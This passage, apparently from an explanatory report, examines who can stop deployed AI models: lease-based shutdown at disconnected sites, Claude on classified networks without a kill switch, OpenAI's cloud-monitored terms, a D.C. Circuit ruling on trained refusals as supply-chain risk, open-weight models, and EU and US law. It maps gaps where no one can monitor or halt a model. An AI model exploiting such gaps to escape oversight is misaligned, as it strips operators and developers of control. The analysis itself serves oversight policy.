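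Suppose the example operator had been serving such a model, and one site had lost its link at 5 pm that day. The other 19 sites would have stopped serving it at 9:59 pm, and the disconnected site would have continued until its link returned at 11 pm. If the link had stayed down, a nine-hour lease would have stopped the model between 1 am and 2 am. This order is a fairly weak argument for ten-minute leases, because it took more than four hours to carry out on a working network.

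### Claude on classified networks

Anthropic had described the opposite arrangement to a court seven weeks earlier. The Pentagon was using Claude on classified networks through a partner's platform. According to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), the company can't log in to these systems, see how anyone uses the model, or run classifiers and other monitoring there. It also can't change a deployed model without the Pentagon's knowledge, and has "no back door or remote kill switch".

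Anthropic can influence such a model only before the Department deploys it. For national security customers, Anthropic trains special versions that are more willing to handle classified material, and the government tests each version before use. After deployment, the Department decides when to stop the model.

The Department disputed parts of this account. One of its officials, Emil Michael, submitted a declaration listing ways he claimed Anthropic could affect a model even after delivery. Anthropic replied that its engineers could get access only if the Department granted it, and would then work under the Department's supervision.

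The contract prohibited the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. If Anthropic's account in the brief is right, the company also had no technical way to enforce these terms or its usage policy in the Department's operations, so it had to rely on the model's training and the Department's compliance.

### OpenAI's cloud-only terms

OpenAI criticised this kind of arrangement when it announced its own classified contract on 28 February. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says, without naming a company, that other AI labs have reduced their guardrails and relied mainly on usage policies. Under OpenAI's terms, the model stays in the cloud and OpenAI runs the safety software. OpenAI can update its classifiers, and its security-cleared engineers and safety researchers stay involved.

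The agreement excludes edge devices because they might allow the model to be used in autonomous lethal weapons. The precaution is sensible because a weapon that depends on a distant cloud is useless when its link fails. But a weapon with a good connection could still query a cloud model, so the exclusion alone doesn't prevent this use. OpenAI also relies on its classifiers and on contract language that cites the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09.

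| | Fable 5 as a public service | Claude on classified networks | OpenAI's classified cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the developer stop the model? | Yes, as it did in June | No, according to Anthropic | Probably, since it runs the safety software |
| Can the developer see misuse? | Yes | No | Yes, through its classifiers and cleared staff |
| Who can update the filters? | Anthropic | The Department controls any change | OpenAI |
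| Can a user cut off from the cloud keep working? | No | Only if the model runs on the user's side of the break | No |

OpenAI published these terms more than three months before the White House memorandum of 5 June, which requires that no company be able to disable an AI system that US forces depend on. A developer that controls the safety software could probably block all requests, so the terms may be hard to reconcile with the memorandum.

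### Who should be able to stop the model

Developers have good reasons to want continuing oversight. They see attacks across many customers, so they often learn about a new one before any single operator does. They may also be the only people who can retrain the model or its classifiers. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's own models were causing the harm, and stopping them depended on OpenAI's staff being able to reach the systems.

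An operator can reasonably see the same access as a threat. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) summarises the Pentagon's fear that Anthropic might "pull the plug at any time". The fear grew after an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Even so, a commander who doubts a system will work tomorrow can't safely plan around it.

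Civilian operators have similar worries. On 12 June, a German hospital that used Fable 5 would have lost it in an evening because of an order from another country's government. Anthropic thought the order was unjustified but carried it out. Any government that can give a developer orders can therefore use the developer's power to stop a model.

Either side's preferred arrangement may leave users without the model when they need it during an outage. Under OpenAI's terms, they get no service when they can't reach the cloud. An operator that controls its own copy can help them only if that copy is on their side of the broken connection. For example, a ship's doctor who loses contact with shore may find a weaker model on board much more useful than an excellent one on land.

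One possible compromise is to give the operator's staff an immediate stop switch and the developer a slower one. The developer would periodically renew a long-term permission for the model to run, and could stop the model only by declining to renew and letting the permission expire. The permission might need to last 180 days, which is how long the Pentagon gave its offices to remove Claude when it decided to stop using it. With monthly renewals, the operator would have at least 150 days to find a replacement after a refusal.

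But a permission that lasts for months does almost nothing to stop misuse that starts while it is still valid. The arrangement works only if the operator monitors the model and is willing to use its own switch. A developer that doesn't trust an operator to do this shouldn't supply the model for an isolated network, because no contract term can replace that oversight.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

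The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed all lawful uses of Claude. Anthropic refused to drop its two prohibitions, and in March 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk under a 2018 procurement law. Anthropic challenged the designation in the federal appeals court in Washington.

On 25 September, the court ruled against Anthropic by two votes to one. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) quotes the law's definition, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product so as to deny or disrupt its use. Judge Katsas, writing for the majority, held that the Department had "ample support" for finding such a risk. He gave three main reasons:

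- Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude that prevent it from doing certain tasks.
- These restrictions had stopped Claude from doing what government users asked on more than one occasion.
- The dispute over the operation abroad had left the Department unsure whether Claude would work when needed.

The majority also rejected Anthropic's free speech claim, finding that the Department had excluded the company for refusing a contract term and not for its views on regulating AI.

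The absence of a kill switch didn't change the result. The majority answered that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour in each new version, and that the Department can't use AI systems "trapped in amber", Bot Mutiny reports. An isolated network eventually needs new versions, so the developer can still influence the model it runs. At the hearing in May, Judge Rao had called the model a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. So government testing before deployment may not have reassured the court much either.

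Judge Henderson dissented over the meaning of "manipulate". The majority had decided that the law requires no bad motive. CCIA, a trade group that supported Anthropic in court, explains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that Henderson read the word alongside its neighbours, such as "sabotage", and concluded that it covers only deliberately subversive and deceptive acts. In her view, the law doesn't cover a supplier's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions the government dislikes. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to accept the Department's demands or risk the same label.

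Henderson's reading seems closer to the ordinary meaning of a supply chain attack, in which the buyer doesn't know what the supplier has done. Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. The majority's practical concern is still reasonable, because an open restriction can also make a system fail when someone needs it. But the Department could have addressed it by choosing another supplier, without declaring Anthropic a security risk.

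On 27 August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California had set aside a parallel designation made under a narrower law. In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the court called the government's record "slim" and found that the designation was unconstitutional retaliation. The appeals court held that this decision didn't control its case. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted on 20 November that the court would probably agree.

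The court decided only whether the Department could exclude a supplier. It didn't require or forbid remote stop mechanisms. For someone designing an isolated site, the most important part of the ruling is that the Department may treat trained refusals as a security risk. Those refusals are especially valuable where nobody can keep an external filter current. A supplier should therefore document what its model will refuse and let the buyer test those refusals before deployment.

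### Models that anyone can download

A downloadable open-weight model runs without a controller operated by its developer. Its licence may prohibit some uses, but the developer can't see what a downloaded copy is doing, update its filter or turn it off. An order like the one of 12 June could stop new downloads from the developer's website, but would have no technical effect on existing copies.

An operator with 20 sites still needs its own central controller for such a model, and the methods for leases, quotas and logs work the same way. The operator has to do all the work itself, including finding out about new attacks, but no supplier can interrupt the service.

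Open-weight models also weaken the case for keeping a comparable closed model off a disconnected site. If an attacker can download an equally capable model and run it without a filter, stopping the site's copy prevents less harm. Anthropic made a similar point about Fable 5 when it said other public models could find the same software flaws. The argument doesn't apply to abilities that no open-weight model has yet, which are probably the ones that matter most. It is also weak for agents, because downloading a model doesn't give an attacker the site's passwords or its customers' data.

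### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a general rule on stopping AI systems. Article 14 covers high-risk systems, such as those that triage emergency patients or help run critical infrastructure. The people overseeing such a system must be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe state. Article 15 requires these systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those in their environment, and mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to do this.

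Both articles have consequences for a lost connection, though neither mentions one. A broken link is a fault in the system's environment. If the only stop button is at the centre, the people responsible can't use it during a partition, so an operator of a high-risk system would be wise to put one at the site and give someone there the authority to press it. The term "safe state" also leaves room for an agent to reach a safe stopping point before it halts.

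The Act doesn't cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and many ordinary chatbots aren't high-risk. Under the 2024 text, these duties would have applied to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. Operators should check which date now applies.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents. Developers must report within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, where the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Neither law requires a way to stop a deployed model or sets rules for what the model should do when it loses contact. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut down models under their control, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

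The reporting deadlines start when a developer learns of an incident. Logs from a six-hour outage would normally arrive early enough for the developer to report on time. If an isolated network never sends logs out, the developer may never learn of an incident and so may never have to report it. An operator can close this gap by contract, for example by promising to tell the developer about serious incidents within three days, even if someone has to carry the message out by hand.
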